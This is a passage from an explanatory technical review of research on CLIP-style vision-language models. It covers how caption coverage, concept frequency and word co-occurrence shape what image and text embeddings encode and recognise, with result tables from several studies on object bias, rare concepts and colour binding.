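Cai and colleagues first tested whether trained networks behave as the theorem predicts using artificial data with ten properties. They passed the properties through randomly chosen networks to produce stand-ins for images and captions, trained two encoders, and then tried to predict each property from the embeddings. In one setting, the captions contained eight of the ten properties, and random noise corrupted two of those eight three quarters of the time. The table shows how much of each property's variation a linear probe could predict from the image embedding, where 1 is perfect.

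| Property | Properties independent | Properties correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Named correctly (six) | 0.95–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Named but often corrupted (two) | 0.00–0.01 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Never named (two) | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The results matched the theorem almost exactly when the properties were independent. When they were correlated, the probe recovered much of what the captions had omitted, because the named properties predicted it. In another setting, the captions named three properties and each embedding had five numbers, two more than necessary. With independent properties, the probe still recovered at most 4 per cent of the variation in any omitted property, so in this small system the two extra numbers held little information about what the captions left out.

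Omitting a property from captions hurts users who need it, but it can also help when the test data will differ in that property. The researchers trained a classifier on the embeddings and then distorted two of the properties in the test data. The classifications were better when the encoder had been trained on captions that left out or corrupted those properties.

The next test used MPI3D-Complex, a set of 460,800 photographs, each showing one of four objects (a coffee cup, a tennis ball, a croissant or a beer cup). Because the set contains every combination of object, colour, size, camera height, background and position, no property predicts another. The researchers generated captions from templates, starting with colour alone and adding one property at a time. Probes predicted the named properties well and the omitted ones poorly. When captions named only colour, embeddings of two to four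 numbers gave nearly perfect colour predictions, but the omitted properties remained hard to predict at every embedding size.

In the corruption tests on these photographs, the researchers replaced a property with a random value in 90 per cent of captions. The random value could match the original by chance, so with three possible backgrounds, a caption named the right one about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Captions this unreliable carry very little information about the background, so the result cannot show whether occasional errors have the same effect.

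To test correlated properties, the researchers rendered 100,000 images of objects such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon. In this dataset, Causal3DIdent, an object's colour depends partly on its position. When captions named only shape and horizontal position, probes could partly predict the object's colour too. Naming the spotlight's position likewise made the colours of the spotlight and the background easier to predict.

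These experiments support the general pattern in the theorem, but none used CLIP's loss. Unlike CLIP's, their losses also compared pictures with other pictures and captions with other captions. Their embeddings had at most ten numbers, while CLIP's have at least 512.

### Caption coverage and recognition in OpenCLIP

Cai and colleagues also examined two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They listed 146 concepts in 15 groups, including animals, colours, textures, emotions and photo-editing effects, and counted how many captions contained each concept's name or a related expression. On average, a colour term appeared in 2.16 per cent of captions, an object in 1.63 per cent, an editing effect such as sepia or HDR in 0.0118 per cent, and a stereotype such as "gangster look" in 0.0003 per cent.

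The researchers then searched Flickr for each concept, removed irrelevant pictures by hand, and tested whether the models could match each picture to the right name among those in its group. Both models did better on groups that appear often in captions, such as animals and objects, than on personality traits and emotions.

The researchers warn that this does not prove omission caused the errors. Their counts give the share of all captions that contain a word, not a mention rate. The groups also differ in how visible their concepts are. A giraffe is easy to recognise, while "deserving" may not describe anything a camera can record, and the models were tested on only 15 pictures with that label. For such concepts, a low score may reflect the label more than the model. A low score also does not show that the model has no associations with a stereotype, since the test measures only whether it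 can choose the name used in the Flickr search.

### Why models favour objects

The theorem sorts properties into those that captions report reliably and the rest. Schrodi and colleagues studied the more common situation, in which captions mention every property some of the time but some properties far more often than others. In their explanation, the image encoder must produce an embedding without access to the caption, so the embedding cannot depend on whether the caption mentions colour. If colour had a large effect on the embedding, the image would match its caption less well whenever the caption left colour out. The encoder therefore does better by giving most weight to what captions nearly always mention, which is usually the main object. The text encoder has an easier task, because whatever the caption mentions is probably in the picture.

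The researchers call this difference "information imbalance" because a picture contains much more information than its caption. It would explain why shared objects affect similarity more than shared attributes do in most contrastive models, a pattern known as object bias.

One test of this explanation used pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, with or without swelling and fractures. The captions were strings of words such as "5-large-yellow". Five small models were each trained on captions that always named one chosen property, such as colour or thickness, plus another picked at random. Each model became biased towards the property that its captions always named. Only the captions differed between models, so they must have caused the difference in bias.

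A further experiment separated the mention rate from the total number of times a word appears. Captions always named the digit, and there are ten digits, so each digit word appeared in 10 per cent of captions. Swelling has only two values, so each of its terms quickly becomes common as the mention rate rises. The last column gives the bias towards digits (zero means no bias) for embeddings with 12, 15 and 18 dimensions.

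| Captions with a given digit word | Captions with a given swelling term | Mention rate of swelling | Bias towards digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.34 |
| 10% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.34, 0.25, 0.31 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.29, 0.30, 0.29 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.22 |

In the first row every word is equally common, yet the model is strongly biased towards digits. The bias persists in the later rows, where each swelling term is more common than any digit word, so total word counts cannot explain it. But it shrinks as the mention rates of the other properties rise, which fits the explanation that Schrodi and colleagues proposed for LAION.

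A smaller bias towards digits remains in the last row, where captions always name every property, so the mention rate does not explain everything either. The remaining bias may come from the number of values each property can take. Learning which of ten digits a picture shows provides 3.3 bits of information, while learning whether the digit is swollen provides at most one, so the digit does more to identify the right caption.

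### Shortening captions on real photographs

Digits described with a vocabulary of 26 words are very different from web photographs, so Schrodi and colleagues also trained CLIP models on 9.3 million image-caption pairs from CC12M, another web collection. They trained one model on the full captions, a second on captions with either the first or the second half removed, and a third on a randomly chosen quarter of each caption.

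These runs measured a different effect of information imbalance, the modality gap. In most contrastive models, picture and caption embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. The researchers argue that incomplete captions contribute to this gap. An encoder that cannot predict what a caption will mention cannot match it exactly, so training reduces the loss more by pushing pictures and captions apart in general, which lowers the similarity of wrong pairs.

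As the researchers expected, the gap was smallest with full captions. The model trained on full captions was also clearly better at finding the right caption for a picture than the one trained on half captions, although their final losses on held-out data were very similar. A separate experiment without text gave the same result for the gap. The researchers trained two copies of an image encoder to match photographs with themselves, and the gap ended at 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they randomly cropped one of the two photographs half the time, it ended at 0.149.

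In the CC12M runs, removing words from real captions made the models worse at matching pictures with text. The researchers did not report object bias for these models, so the only controlled evidence on whether removing words increases it comes from the digit experiments. Among the 98 existing models they compared, those trained on larger datasets had less object bias, but the models also differed in many other ways. Models that were more accurate on objects also tended to be more accurate on attributes, which suggests that a model can favour objects in its similarity scores and still recognise colours and materials well.

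### Camera and compression traces in 47 encoders

Captions rarely mention how an image was compressed, so if training kept only what captions mention, a model like CLIP should encode little about compression. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested this on 47 image encoders, of which 24 were trained on images paired with text, 11 on ImageNet's class labels, and 12 on images alone.

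The researchers compressed, sharpened or resized ordinary photographs using randomly chosen settings, then trained linear probes on image encoders to identify the setting. Because the settings were random, the probes could not infer them from what the pictures showed. Many of the changes were too subtle for people to notice. The encoders trained on images and text did best overall. Some exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing, where guessing gives 17, 33 and 33 per cent. The encoders trained on images alone generally did worst.

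Identifying the camera was harder to test, because people photograph different things with different cameras. The researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data and covered the central 95 per cent of each, so that almost none of the subject remained. They also kept each photographer's pictures out of either the training or the test data. Guessing would identify the manufacturer 11 per cent of the time. Every encoder trained on text did so more than 20 per cent of the time, and some passed 30 per cent, which no image-only encoder did. The differences between the groups were smaller than for compression, and image-only encoders did best on some camera settings.

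The researchers also tested similarity by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject. All the encoders did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, and those trained on text were affected most. An encoder that was nearly perfect when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera could fall below 85 per cent when they came from the same type. The type of camera therefore influenced which pictures the encoders treated as similar, even though captions seldom mention it.

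This is hard to reconcile with any rule that a model does not learn what people do not name, or with mention rate as the only influence on similarity. But it does not show that captions taught the models about cameras, because the encoders also differed in their training pictures and in how the developers altered those pictures during training. Some encoders trained on class labels, mostly from the ConvNeXt family of networks, also identified compression very well, and a class label such as "dog" contains no more information about compression than a caption does.

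### How unnamed information survives

One way a property that captions omit can remain predictable is through correlation with something they do name. Suppose that 90 per cent of cups are red, 90 per cent of plates are blue, and no caption mentions colour. A probe could still guess the colour correctly 90 per cent of the time from an embedding that records only shape. The theorem allows this because it rules out only embeddings that respond to colour separately from shape. For the same reason, Cai and colleagues warn that leaving a sensitive attribute out of captions does not guarantee that it will stay out of a model's predictions. Chest X-ray models, for example, retain traces of demographic traits.

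Testing a probe on examples that break a correlation can reveal whether the probe depends on it. If plates are usually blue and the embedding contains only shape, the probe will call a red plate blue. Ramos and colleagues used random compression settings and paired photographs for a similar purpose, and traces of the compression and the camera remained. The camera became easier to identify when they covered less of each Flickr photograph, so the subject does normally give additional clues about the camera.

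Training could also reward an encoder for detecting a property that no caption names, if that property correlates with how captions are written. For example, a website may compress its pictures in a certain way and write its captions in a certain style, so detecting the compression would help the encoder match pictures to captions. This could help explain the compression results, but nobody has tested it in these models.

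Very few properties are absent from web captions. At the average rate of 0.0118 per cent for editing effects, 400 million captions would contain about 47,000 mentions of each effect. The theorem assumes that captions always omit the property, whereas in the calculation with $1+q$ bits these mentions still leave a small incentive to learn it. Training also stops before it reaches an ideal solution. Even in the small Causal3DIdent experiments, the text embeddings kept some information about which sentence template had produced the caption. Under the theorem, an optimal embedding would have excluded this information because the template does not appear in the picture.

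The most general explanation is that CLIP's loss gives an encoder little reason to discard what captions omit. In the chipped-cup example, the third number in the image embedding recorded the chip, and every caption's embedding had a zero there. The dot product multiplies the two, so the chip adds nothing to the similarity with any caption. Scaling the image embedding to length one shrinks its other numbers by about half a per cent, which a slightly larger $\gamma$ offsets. The theorem's objective, by contrast, counts the distance between the two embeddings, so it would penalise a 0.1 in the image embedding where the caption's has a zero.

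An encoder can pick up such information without captions. The earlier experiments with probes showed that simple visual features are readable even from an untrained network. Training that neither uses nor penalises a feature may leave it largely in place.

Image-only training, by contrast, often penalises some of these features. Developers change a picture's colours, blur it or turn it grey, and train the encoder to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings, which requires it to ignore the changes. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was why image-only encoders carried fewer traces of compression, so they trained CLIP-style models on 15 million captioned pictures with and without such alterations, both from scratch and from an existing OpenCLIP model.

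The alterations greatly reduced both the probes' accuracy on compression and other processing and the influence of processing on which objects the model recognised. The reduction for camera settings was smaller and less consistent. Both versions learned from the same captioned collection, so how developers alter the images can determine whether a model retains information that the captions omit. Alterations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, which also learns from paired text, carries less information about JPEG compression than other such models even though its developers did not use heavy alterations. Ramos and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause with certainty, partly because retraining large models is expensive and many of the original datasets are private.

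## How often a concept must be named

Captions name most concepts at least occasionally, so a model's developers need to know how many mentions are enough. The broadest measurement so far found no threshold. Recognition improves steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each equal gain requires more data than the last. But rare concepts also tend to be hard to see and hard to label, and separating these effects from the effect of rarity takes further experiments.

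### The log-linear curve

Udandarao and colleagues compared how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data with how well 34 models handled them. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP and 24 were image generators. The models had trained on five public collections, the largest with about 400 million image-text pairs. The concepts came from 27 tests of classification, retrieval (finding the picture that matches a caption, or the reverse) and image generation.

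To count a concept in captions, the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form and looked for captions containing all the words of the concept's name. To count it in images, they gave a tagging model a short description of each concept and accepted only tags with a score of at least 0.7, which avoids false tags but misses some real cases. Their main count includes only pairs where both the caption and the image contain the concept. In 5 per cent of pairs in LAION-400M, and 36 per cent in the Flickr collection YFCC-15M, the caption and image shared none of the listed concepts.

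For CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} f$$

Here $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in examples. The pattern held for every collection and network design tested, and when only captions or only images were counted. The table shows average classification accuracy, in per cent, for concepts grouped by the number of matching pairs.

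| Training collection and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

In the CC-12M model, accuracy rises by about 31 points over three tenfold increases in the number of examples, so $b$ is roughly 10. Suppose this model has seen a concept 100 times and recognises it 40 per cent of the time. It needs another 900 examples to reach 50 per cent, another 9,000 to reach 60 per cent, and another 90,000 to reach 70 per cent. Doubling the examples adds about three points at any stage.

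The line is only an approximation. In the LAION model, accuracy rises by 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points over the three steps, and it cannot rise past 100 per cent. Accuracy also dipped for the most frequent concepts in the two smallest collections. The researchers suggest this is because very common words are often ambiguous, like "watch" and "bear", or cover many different-looking things, like "dog".

### Concepts with a count of zero

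The researchers left concepts with no matching pairs out of their main graphs because a count of zero may only mean that the counting method missed them. Models trained on the smaller collections do clearly worse on these concepts than on those with one to ten examples. The LAION-400M model does slightly better on them, at 60.4 per cent compared with 58.9 per cent.

This does not show that the model recognises concepts that no caption names. The tagger may have missed some examples, or the captions may use a different name for the concept. Some of the tests also have only ten classes, so a model can score well by ruling out the alternatives.

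### Whether rarity itself causes the errors

A rare snake may look almost the same as a common one, and fewer people can identify it, so its captions may be both fewer and worse. The curve also combines 17 classification tests of very different difficulty. If the rare concepts come mostly from tests on bird species and aircraft models, and the common ones from tests on everyday objects, accuracy would rise with frequency even if frequency had no effect.

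Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do well on common concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They took a 200-million-pair version of LAION, removed the 50 million pairs most similar to test images, and examined a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear pattern remained. In a second control, the pattern also remained in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions, whose mix of concepts differs from the web's. Neither control fully rules out visual difficulty as an explanation, since a snake that is hard to tell from other snakes in photographs may be hard to tell from them in artificial pictures too.

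Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted how often LAION captions mention each ImageNet class. An OpenCLIP model averaged 55.2 per cent accuracy on the rarest fifth of the classes and 64.8 per cent on the rest. The gap is smaller than the curve might suggest, but because all the classes belong to one test, it shows that the pattern doesn't come only from combining easy and hard tests.

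Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag from 290 of the least frequent concepts on their list. It has 130,000 web images, which they checked by hand. All 40 CLIP-type models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet.

| Training collection and model | ImageNet | Let It Wag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data, ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 30.5 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 60.2 | 32.9 | 27.4 |
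| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 72.7 | 46.6 | 26.2 |
| LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 51.0 | 24.2 |
| DataComp-DFN, ViT-H/14 | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

The paper describes the drop as up to 20 points, but its full results in the table include several larger drops. The strongest models have smaller drops. Visual difficulty might explain the lower scores on Let It Wag, because the test includes many similar birds and closely related aircraft such as the Airbus A300B4 and A310. The number of options can't explain them, because Let It Wag has fewer classes than ImageNet.

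Stronger evidence comes from changing how often a model sees something while keeping the test the same. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, grouped captioned images into clusters with the help of an image-only encoder. They then chose how many examples $S_i$ to draw from cluster $i$, which contains $c_i$ pairs:

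$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

$T$ is the total number of examples to draw, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly a cluster's size affects its share of them. Every pair has the same chance of selection when $\alpha = 1$, while every cluster supplies the same number of examples when $\alpha = 0$. The researchers used $\alpha = 0.2$, so a cluster a thousand times larger than another supplies only about four times as many examples. They repeated pairs from clusters that were too small to fill their share.

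Models trained on the same number of examples then scored as follows:

| Sampling | ImageNet | Let It Wag |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same half of the data throughout | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| Random, new half in each pass | 66.2 | 36.2 |
| Rebalanced, same selection throughout | 68.0 | 43.7 |
| Rebalanced, new selection in each pass | 69.2 | 46.5 |

Rebalancing raised scores on Let It Wag by 8 to 10 points and on ImageNet by about 3. The birds and aircraft were as hard to tell apart as before, so visual difficulty can't explain the improvement. But Liang and colleagues balanced clusters of similar images without counting individual names. Part of the gain could also come from training less on near-duplicates in the large clusters.

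Random sampling already favours large clusters. In shorter training runs, favouring them even more ($\alpha = 2$) lowered the Let It Wag score from 13.4 to 5.1. Sampling equally from all clusters gave 19.5, slightly below the 20.2 for $\alpha = 0.2$, so complete equality was unnecessary.

### The word and the concept

A model that scores low on a rare name may have learned little about the concept, or may have learned it under another name. Parashar and colleagues distinguished these cases by changing only the name. They asked a language model for synonyms of each class name, counted how often each appeared in LAION's captions, and used the most common one in the prompt. For example, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is about ten times as frequent.

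Average accuracy on eight tests rose from 62.6 to 66.0 per cent with the same pictures and image encoder. Accuracy on flowers, which often have several common names, rose from 68.0 to 76.6 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 62.9 to 63.6 per cent. Accuracy on food barely changed, from 80.9 to 81.0 per cent.

Some of this gain may come from using clearer names as well as more common ones. For example, the flower "thorn apple" is also called "datura". When the researchers prompted image generators with "thorn apple", one added thorns to the flower and another drew an apple with thorns. "Datura" avoids that confusion regardless of how often it appears in captions.

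Better names also left most of the gap between rare and common concepts in place. Across nine tests, the rarest fifth of classes gained 4.4 points and the others gained 2.1, narrowing the gap from 13.2 to 10.9 points. The researchers then trained a classifier on the frozen embeddings, using up to 500 LAION images per class, and combined it with the improved names. Common classes scored 6.8 points higher than with the original names and rare ones 3.5 points higher, so the gap widened to 16.5. If the names were the only problem, a classifier trained on balanced examples should help rare classes at least as much as common ones. LAION may also have had fewer good training images of the rare classes.

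Archives face a version of this problem because their catalogues use specialist terms. Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, studied three collections of historical photographs labelled with terms from the Art and Architecture Thesaurus. For each term, they measured how similar the embeddings of its photographs were to one another, and how close the term's text embedding was to the average of those photograph embeddings. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

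They then split the terms at the median of each measure and checked how well CLIP found the photographs. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant photographs appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Photographs | Name | German colonial photographs | Catalan press photographs | FAIR Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Close | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.444 |
| Similar | Distant | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.162 |
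| Varied | Close | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.315 |
| Varied | Distant | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.114 |

In two collections, the worst results were for terms such as "featherwork" and "mineheads". The photographs for each term lie close together but far from its name, so the name matches none of them. When the photographs are more varied, a few may lie near the name by chance.

Further training on the archives' photographs and terms raised the average score from 0.114 to about 0.25. It mostly moved names closer to their photographs and did not consistently make the photographs more similar to one another. For many of these terms, then, the image encoder had already grouped the photographs, but the name was not close to them. The study did not count the terms in CLIP's original training data, so it cannot show that rarity caused the mismatch.

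In the three archives, a term's level in the thesaurus had almost no correlation with how well CLIP found its photographs (0.003 across all the collections), even though photographs for broader terms tended to be more varied. This result also complicates the idea that CLIP handles general terms badly. Earlier work had found far better results for descriptions such as "people chopping vegetables" than for abstract phrases such as "working class life".

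### New combinations of familiar things

A model might recognize a rare concept by combining concepts it has already learned. Someone who has never heard of a zebra could pick one out from the phrase "a horse with black and white stripes". If models did this reliably, how often captions name zebras would matter less.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested a simpler ability, recognising familiar objects in new combinations. They took 945 nouns from the captions of two standard retrieval tests and kept the examples whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. These examples made up 17 to 44 per cent of the tests in which a model searches for an image from a caption, and 89 to 98 per cent of those in which it searches for a caption from an image.

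The models found the right image almost as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. The difference was slightly larger when they searched for captions. Success also depended on how often the individual objects occurred, combined as a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n\right)^{1/n}$$

If one object occurs 100 times and another a million times, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. The rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean much more than it lowers the ordinary average.

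The study shows that CLIP doesn't need to have seen a whole scene before. Every object had appeared in both a caption and its image, so the study doesn't show that CLIP can recognise an object that no caption ever named. The criterion for a new combination is also easy to meet when a scene has many objects. A picture of a dog, a bench and a kite counts as new if those three never appeared together, even if dogs and benches often did.

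Descriptions are closer to the zebra case. CuPL adds a visual description, written by a language model, to each class name. In Parashar and colleagues' comparison, this raised accuracy on textures from 54.5 to 59.1 per cent and on ImageNet from 62.9 to 63.7, but lowered it on flowers from 68.0 to 65.8. Because the class names were still included, this is also only indirect evidence about unnamed concepts.

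The company an object keeps also affects how well CLIP recognises it. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured whether two words appear together in captions more often than their separate frequencies predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts. If 1 per cent of captions mention a dog and 1 per cent mention a ball, chance predicts both words in one caption out of 10,000. If they appear together in one out of 1,000, the ratio of observed to predicted frequency is 10. This measure lets researchers study pairings separately from the frequency of each word.

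Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and tested how accurately CLIP identified the object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5 per cent of pictures with the most typical pairings than for the 5 per cent with the least typical. Larger models barely narrowed the gap, which was 14.8 points for the smallest model and 13.4 for the largest. Accuracy on real photographs fell by up to 10 points when Qu and Xie pasted in a small picture of something not usually paired with the object.

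These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues, because CLIP can find a scene that combines things in a new way and still use the surroundings as evidence about the object. A tennis racket makes a small yellow blur more likely to be a ball, so the surroundings may have helped CLIP with familiar pairings as well as misleading it with unfamiliar ones.

### Counts in a collection and mentions in a picture

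The log-linear curve compares how well a model recognises different concepts across a collection, whereas object bias compares how much different properties of the same picture affect its embedding. So the curve doesn't conflict with the digit experiments, where mention rate affected object bias even when the words were equally common.

In the earlier imaginary collection, more captions named wood than labradors or pangolins, so judging by the curve alone, a model should match "wooden" to pictures better than it matches the other two words. But wood also had by far the lowest mention rate, so the chair can dominate the embedding of a photograph of a wooden chair even if the model has learned the word "wooden" well.

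The two quantities are also related. If $n$ pictures show a concept and captions mention it at a rate $m$, the number of matching pairs is

$$f = nm, \qquad \log f = \log n + \log m.$$

Increasing the number of pictures $n$ tenfold has the same effect on $f$ as increasing the mention rate $m$ tenfold, but only a change in $m$ affects how reliably captions mention what is in their pictures. A larger collection of the same kind increases $n$ without changing $m$. Udandarao and colleagues' curve does not separate the two effects.

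### Whether a larger collection closes the gap

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one, ten and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, without filtering for quality or language. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so a model trained on ten billion pairs processed each pair ten times. The table gives the accuracy of their largest model.

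| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, by name | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Household objects worldwide, by name | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks, by name | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Where a household photograph was taken, from ten labelled examples per place | 40.9 | 46.3 |

The extra data made no significant difference across standard benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content. It significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity, but the largest gain in the table came from a test that used labelled pictures instead of names. The image encoder may therefore have learned more about unfamiliar places than it learned to link to words.

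Recognition by name improved much less than one might expect from the log-linear curve, given ten times as many pairs. One likely reason is that the total amount of training stayed the same. A concept that makes up one in a million pairs appeared about 100,000 times in training with either collection, but in more varied pictures with the larger one. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that using a new random half of the data in each pass added 0.7 points on Let It Wag, while showing small clusters more often added at least 8. A rare concept's share of training may matter more than the number of different pictures of it, at least once a collection is large.

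Results were similar for rare languages. Maori made up 0.001 per cent of the 100 billion pairs and Telugu 0.036 per cent. Wang and colleagues raised seven such languages to 1 per cent each, which improved retrieval in those languages and slightly worsened it in more common ones. They also tried a common way of improving web data, keeping only the pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as good matches. This improved results on Western benchmarks but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity, which rely more on rare content.

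More data also left some skewed associations unchanged. Given a random ImageNet picture and the labels "Male" and "Female", the models assigned "Male" about 85 per cent of the time, whether they were trained on 10 billion or 100 billion pairs.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2025 on videos of 11 emotions, with the same number of videos for each. The researchers had no access to the training data of newer models, so they used word frequency in books as a rough substitute. How well the models recognised an emotion correlated strongly with how often English books use its name, at 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.54 for happiness, 0.07 for disappointment and 0 for helplessness.

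The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence about cause, since it covers only 11 words and measures frequency indirectly. Disappointment may also be harder to see in a face than happiness. Two video classifiers that used no captions also struggled with disappointment, scoring about 0.2 on it and 0.7 on happiness. But the subtler emotions were also rare in the labelled videos they learned from. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on a sixth as many videos, with equal numbers for each emotion, the classifiers' predictions became more even. The same retraining improved Qwen2.5-VL's recognition of rare emotions, so difficulty alone does not explain its errors.

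## How rarely named concepts are distorted

When captions rarely name something, the model may still give a specific wrong answer. For example, it may count four legs on a dog that has five, or return pictures of dogs for a search that excludes dogs. Such errors can have three causes: the image embedding may lack the information, the text encoder may give two different descriptions nearly the same embedding, or both embeddings may contain the information but in directions that are not aligned, so their dot product does not reflect it. Only the first means that the model failed to represent what the picture shows.

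### Unusual cases read as usual ones

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in pictures of familiar things and asked chatbots neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The pictures included five-legged dogs, Adidas shoes with four stripes, altered flags and game boards, optical illusions, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. Image generators produced the animals and logos, and the researchers discarded unconvincing pictures by hand.

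Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of their answers matched the familiar version. Accuracy on questions about animal legs was 2.12 per cent. The average would be about 11 per cent without the optical illusions, which had yes-or-no questions that the models answered about as well as guessing.

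A chatbot's language model reads the image encoder's output, and it has learned from text that dogs have four legs. Vo and colleagues argue that once the model recognises a dog, it answers from that knowledge. When they removed the background, which helps to identify the subject, accuracy rose to 38.14 per cent and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12 per cent. They also cropped the animal pictures in this test, which may have made the legs easier to see. Writing the subject's name into the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

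The models may also count badly, but that alone would not produce three familiar answers in every four. Most of the changes added or removed a single item, so a model that is off by one would often give the familiar number by accident, but it should overcount about as often as it undercounts. The expectation need not come from text. The researchers invented the patterns in the grids, yet 56 per cent of the wrong answers there followed the surrounding cells.

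A linear probe on the image encoders of vision-language models identified the number of legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy, so the error seems to arise in how the language model uses the picture. This evidence is indirect, because the developers of the five main models do not release their encoders and the probe must have used others. If the probe compared edited pictures with unedited ones, it may also have picked up traces of the editing.

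Captions contribute only indirectly to this error. People tend to mention what is unusual, so someone who photographed a five-legged dog would probably say so. But such dogs are rare in the world as well as in text, so assuming that a dog has four legs is nearly always right. Vo and colleagues found similar behaviour in the later models GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025. In models that reason before answering, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the reasoning got longer, then fell.

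### Properties attached to the wrong object

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, made 494 pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side. CLIP had to complete "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. It was right 93 per cent of the time when the picture showed only one object. When there was a second object, it was right 1 per cent of the time and gave the other object's colour 93 per cent of the time, such as "purple" for a lemon next to an aubergine.

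The researchers suggest that CLIP treats both the picture and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. For a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, adding "yellow" to "lemon" contributes little because "lemon" already implies yellow, whereas adding "purple" accounts for the aubergine that the sentence leaves out. As an invented example, suppose an embedding has one number for lemons and one for aubergines, so the picture is (1, 1). "Lemon" contributes (1, 0), "yellow" (0.5, 0) and "purple" (0, 0.5). "Yellow lemon" is then (1.5, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the picture, while "purple lemon" is (1, 0.5), with a similarity of 0.95.

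To test this, Yamada and colleagues used pictures with unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. CLIP gave the right colour 44 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 52 per cent of the time. The usual pairing of words therefore explains why the errors all went in one direction, but not why CLIP could not tell which object was red. That inability is a more general failure known as the binding problem.

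The training objective seems to matter too. BLIP learns from contrastive training and caption writing together, and OFA learns only by producing text.

| Model | Right colour (%) | Other object's colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1 | 93.2 |
| BLIP, matching by embedding | 8.6 | 87.9 |
| BLIP, writing captions | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| OFA | 85.5 | 7.8 |

These models also differ in data and design. A good score on ordinary fruit can also be misleading. When the researchers added layers to a frozen CLIP and trained them on questions about pictures, the new model gave the other object's colour only 9 per cent of the time. When the fruit had unusual colours, however, the model mostly named a colour that was not in the picture, apparently because it had learned what colour things usually are.

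Probing results indicate that much of this fault lies in the comparison between image and text embeddings. In the experiments described earlier, Koishigarina and colleagues could read which colour belonged to which object from both CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings, although its matching of images with captions was near chance. As a control, they built embeddings that were unordered collections of concepts, and the probes were much less accurate on these, at 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text.

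Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, explains why training does not correct the comparison. To learn from "a red car and a blue dog" which colour goes with which object, a model needs to meet the wrong caption "a blue car and a red dog". Web data almost never supplies one. If the model easily tells apart captions with different words, getting the pairing right can lower the loss by at most about

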